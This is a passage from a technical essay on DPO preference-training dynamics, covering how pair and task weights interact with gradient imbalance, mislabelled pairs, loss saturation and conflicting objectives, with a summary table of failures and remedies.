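Measuring the effects directly may be simpler. The developer makes one small update on a group of pairs, records the change in each probe's log-probability, restores the model and moves on to the next group. With 32 pairs per group, this takes roughly an eighth of the computation of one epoch on 60,000 pairs. It also captures the optimiser's rescaling, as long as the developer restores the optimiser's running averages along with the model.

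*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* describes measurements of this kind, first for single pairs and then for combined pairs. In the combined updates, pairs also affected related responses to other prompts. A developer should therefore make one combined step with the chosen weights and check that the probes move as predicted in the table.

### Where the first-order picture misleads

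The effects in the table change during training. In the DPO runs of Wang, Wang and colleagues, the preferred-response term at first moved the model towards its final answers, and the dispreferred-response term moved it away. By about step 3,500 the dispreferred term had begun to move the model towards those answers, and after about step 5,500 the preferred term moved it away from them. A test at one checkpoint would have missed this reversal.

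A negative entry is also a poor reason to remove a term. The researchers tried dropping the dispreferred term for the first 3,000 steps and, in a separate run, the preferred term after step 6,000. Each had a negative inner product with the final answers at the time, but removing such terms lowered the win rate or made training unstable. They suggest that the terms act as regularisers, which keep the model from fitting its current targets too closely. Removing a term also changes the rest of the run, and so changes the final answers. The test is therefore better at ruling out remedies than at choosing the best one.

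A single outlier batch can also decide the sign of a table entry. Extremely large gradients were rare in these experiments, but they usually pushed strongly against the final answers, and without them the total inner product was positive for DPO. The developer should therefore apply the same gradient clipping as in training.

Totals over all parameters may hide differences between layers. *Layer-wise Gradient Disentanglement* (ICML 2026) reports that difficulty understanding a prompt mainly drives updates in the lower layers, while uncertainty about which response is better affects the upper ones. Its method adjusts the pace of learning separately for each kind of difficulty and beat DPO by 4.1% on AlpacaEval 2. If the method only decides when each pair enters training, it is a form of example weighting. Separate learning rates for different layers would instead change the direction of a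 pair's update.

### When one gradient is much larger than another

Suppose a model trains on two tasks with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, and $g_1$ is much longer. Under plain gradient descent on their sum, the second task improves in proportion to $\lVert g_2\rVert^2+\langle g_1,g_2\rangle$. It gets worse only if

$$\cos(g_1,g_2)<-\frac{\lVert g_2\rVert}{\lVert g_1\rVert}.$$

When one task's gradient is 14 times as long as the other's, the combined update harms the task with the smaller gradient if the cosine between them is below −0.07. Rescaling both gradients to the same length moves this threshold to −1, so reweighting fixes the failure unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the gradients are perpendicular, the larger one does no first-order harm to the other task under plain gradient descent, but it can still do harm through clipping or Adam's rescaling.

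Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, studied a similar case in Janus-Pro, which uses one shared language model to answer questions about images and to generate images. It generates each image as 576 tokens, while its text answers are about 30 to 100 tokens long. For DPO, they used 1,300 pairs of answers and 288 pairs of images. In each image pair, the preferred image was a real photograph and the other was a generated picture.

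They measured gradients on 200 single-pair batches for each task. The image gradients were about 14 times as long as the answer gradients in the 7-billion-parameter model and 11 times as long in the 1-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, the cosine between the two tasks' gradients averaged −0.0001. Cosines near zero are normal with so many parameters, so they compared successive batches from the same task as a baseline. Those cosines averaged 0.040 for answers and 0.006 for images, which suggests that the tasks use separate directions.

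The table shows results for the larger model after 1,000 steps. The answer score runs from 0 to 6 and started at 2.49. The image score measures how well a picture matches its prompt and started at 26.87.

| Training | Answer score | Image score | Final loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer pairs only | +0.263 | −0.05 | 0.219 |
| Image pairs only | +0.008 | −0.13 | 0.691 |
| Both, equal weights | −0.005 | +0.06 | 0.693 |
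| Both, PCGrad | +0.018 | −0.15 | 0.689 |
| Both, weights from gradient lengths | +0.014 | +0.15 | 0.652 |
| Both, fixed weights of 0.93 and 0.07 | +0.033 | −0.13 | 0.578 |
| Both, weights from token counts | +0.042 | −0.18 | 0.579 |

Rao and Rachuri's results do not support the clear contrast they draw, in which balancing the gradient sizes protects the answer score while equal weights and PCGrad do not. PCGrad did slightly better than weights based on gradient length, and none of the five joint methods produced a statistically significant change in the answer score (all $p>0.6$). In the smaller model, all five raised the answer score by 0.13 to 0.18 and lowered the image score.

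The losses distinguish the methods better. DPO's loss starts at $\ln 2$, or 0.693, and it barely changed under equal weights or PCGrad. Balancing lowered it, but if the reported loss gives less weight to the image pairs, which did not improve, part of the drop could come from that weighting. Even so, the loss on the answer pairs must have fallen to about 0.57 with fixed weights. PCGrad changes only gradients that conflict, so it had little to change.

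Gradient size cannot be the whole problem, however, because balanced weights recovered only a small part of the gain from giving the image pairs a weight of zero and training on answers alone. The model learned almost nothing from the image pairs even when it trained only on them. Their gradients were large but had little in common from one pair to the next, so they probably cancelled out over the run. Rao and Rachuri blame the way the model splits an image into tokens, and they recommend a different training method or model design.

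Gradients can be just as uneven in reinforcement learning on several tasks. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained models with GRPO and found gradients up to 5.7 times as long (33 times in squared length) for simple arithmetic as for harder mathematics. Yet arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. When they sampled tasks with larger gradients more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. A long gradient therefore doesn't show that a task deserves more weight. They did not test a correction.

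"Gradient imbalance" can also refer to an imbalance between the two responses in one pair. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute DPO's weak results to it and propose reweighting the gradients. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, define it using gradients with respect to the responses' probabilities instead of the model's parameters. If the preferred response has probability 0.10 and the dispreferred one 0.02, the loss is five times as sensitive to a change in the second probability as to the same change in the first. They correct this by raising the weight on the preferred response, up to twice the weight on the dispreferred one.

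On AlpacaEval 2, AdaDPO's best run reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO's best, but there was no real difference on two other benchmarks. We can't infer much from this kind of imbalance about how a training step moves the two responses, because that depends on their parameter gradients.

### Wrong labels and pairs with little left to teach

A wrong label changes only the scalar in front of a pair's gradient. *PORT* (2026) derives the difference between the loss gradients of a pair and its flipped version. For DPO it is

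$$\beta\,(g^+-g^-),$$

however large the margin is. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels on otherwise identical pairs are wrong, the average update is therefore proportional to $(c-\varepsilon)(g^+-g^-)$, which is why conflicting labels hold the margin at a finite value.

Giving mislabeled pairs a weight of zero removes the error completely, so the hard part is finding them. The weight DPO itself gives each pair makes the error worse, because it stays large when the model continues to rank a mislabeled pair opposite to its label.

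Pairs with correct labels can also get too much weight. In an example from *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026), the model gives the correct preference a probability of 50% in one pair and 8% in another. The second pair therefore gets nearly twice the weight, even though its two solutions are almost equally good. Weighting each pair by the difference in quality corrects this, provided that someone has measured the quality.

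Early saturation is the opposite complaint, that DPO's scalar shrinks on pairs the model already gets right. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* describes this as a focus on harder pairs. Once the scalar has dropped to 0.05, multiplying it by a weight of 10 would bring it back to roughly its starting value.

Correcting apparent saturation in DPO may be unwise, because it may often be DPO working as it should. Wang, Wang and colleagues divided the pairs into thirds by the size of DPO's scalar and found that the third with the largest scalars did not consistently contribute most to the final answers. They conclude that the scalar mainly protects against overfitting.

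The scalar may shrink too little for some dispreferred responses. *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, CVPR 2026) makes the same diagnosis of "easy negatives" as *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*. Its method reduces the weight on a dispreferred caption once the caption's average token probability is low, much as Gate-DPO does. In a test with 10,000 simple training examples and 1,000 probes, DPO shifted the model's output distribution about three times as far as this method did.

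They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a 72-billion-parameter model. The full method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Replacing the changing weight with a constant one lowered the score to 141.5, while training on even the easiest dispreferred captions lowered it to 137.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from a simple rule that gives useless dispreferred responses a weight near zero.

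### When the goals are the training losses themselves

If a developer cares only about the losses in the training mix, weights can do anything that a new direction could do in one small step. Let $d$ be the shortest weighted average of the losses' gradients, and suppose it is not zero. Then

$$\langle d,g_i\rangle\ge\lVert d\rVert^2>0\qquad\text{for every loss } i,$$

so a step against $d$ lowers every loss. If some gradient had a smaller inner product with $d$, shifting a little weight to it would make the average shorter still.

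Within-pair weights are a special case because the columns they act on are the goals' gradients, $g^+$ and $-g^-$. The gradient of an unlabelled response is not guaranteed to be one of those columns.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, argue that weighted losses can miss a direction that improves every objective, and Mao and colleagues criticize plain weighted sums on similar grounds. Both are right about fixed weights, but the correction that Chen, Li and colleagues add is itself a non-negative mix of the objectives' gradients, so it amounts to choosing new weights at every step. PCGrad's steps are also weighted sums, although *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists it among methods that modify gradients, separately from those that reweight tasks.

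The choice of weights seems to make a modest difference in practice. In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) compared several rules for weighting four objectives from UltraFeedback. MGDA tends to favour objectives with short gradients, including those that training has nearly satisfied, so their version divides each objective's gradient by its loss before solving for the weights. On Gemma-2-2b-it, only this version improved overall quality significantly, raising the margin of wins over losses by 2.3 percentage points. On instruction following, it won 51.8% of comparisons, compared with 51.4% for equal weights.

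### A table of failures

Another failure comes from a feature that all responses share. *ECHO* (2026) describes how preference training can build up a single shift in the hidden states towards one row of the vocabulary matrix, until the model's output collapses. If every pair adds to this shift, weighting the pairs differently cannot stop it as long as the weights are positive.

The table lists the coarsest kind of weight that repairs each failure. "Experiment" means someone has tried the remedy on a trained model, and "argument" means the conclusion follows from the mathematics or from a toy example.

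| Failure | Mechanism | Coarsest weight that repairs it | New data or direction? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled pairs | the update has the wrong sign | example weight of zero | no, if someone can find the pairs | argument |
| Uneven gradient sizes | one task or pair dominates | one weight per task or pair | no | argument; experiments inconclusive |
| Early loss saturation | DPO's scalar fades | example weight | no | argument; the fading may be useful |
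| Falling preferred probability | overlapping gradients of unequal length | within-pair weights | no, unless the gradients are almost parallel | experiment |
| Squeezing | training pushes down responses that are already unlikely | within-pair weights that follow the response's probability | usually no | experiment |
| Displacement to opposite meanings | the shared hidden state moves towards a bad answer | zero on harmful pairs, if others teach the lesson | yes, if no other pairs do | experiment for dropping pairs; argument for a direction |
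| Confounded features | preferred responses always differ in two ways | example weights, if counterexamples exist | new data, if none exist | experiment, with mixed results for new data |
| Conflict between objectives | loss gradients oppose each other | one weight per objective, updated during training | no, if only these losses matter | argument; small gains in experiments |
| Collapse onto one token | pairs build up a shared displacement | none, if every pair adds to it | probably | argument |

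Several of these failures can occur together. For example, a dataset with unequal gradients may also have confounded features. Correcting the gradient imbalance will not reveal the confounding unless the probes include a response that separates the features.

### Direct comparisons

Very few experiments seem to have compared weights with a change of direction on the same failure. The Janus-Pro study comes closest, but its gradients hardly conflicted, and PCGrad is a way of choosing weights. The projection-only run by Fang and colleagues had no gradient conflicts at all. Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared only weighting rules, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues included no projection method among their baselines.

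The refusal pairs that Razin and colleagues used would make a good test case, because training on them lowered the refusal rate and the probabilities of the labelled responses predicted behaviour poorly. One copy of the model could train with the best example weights the linear program finds, another with new pairs, and a third with the direction for compliance removed. The parameters should move equally far in all three, so that none looks better just because it trained less. The copies could then be compared on refusal rates and on unlabelled responses that played no part in choosing the remedies.
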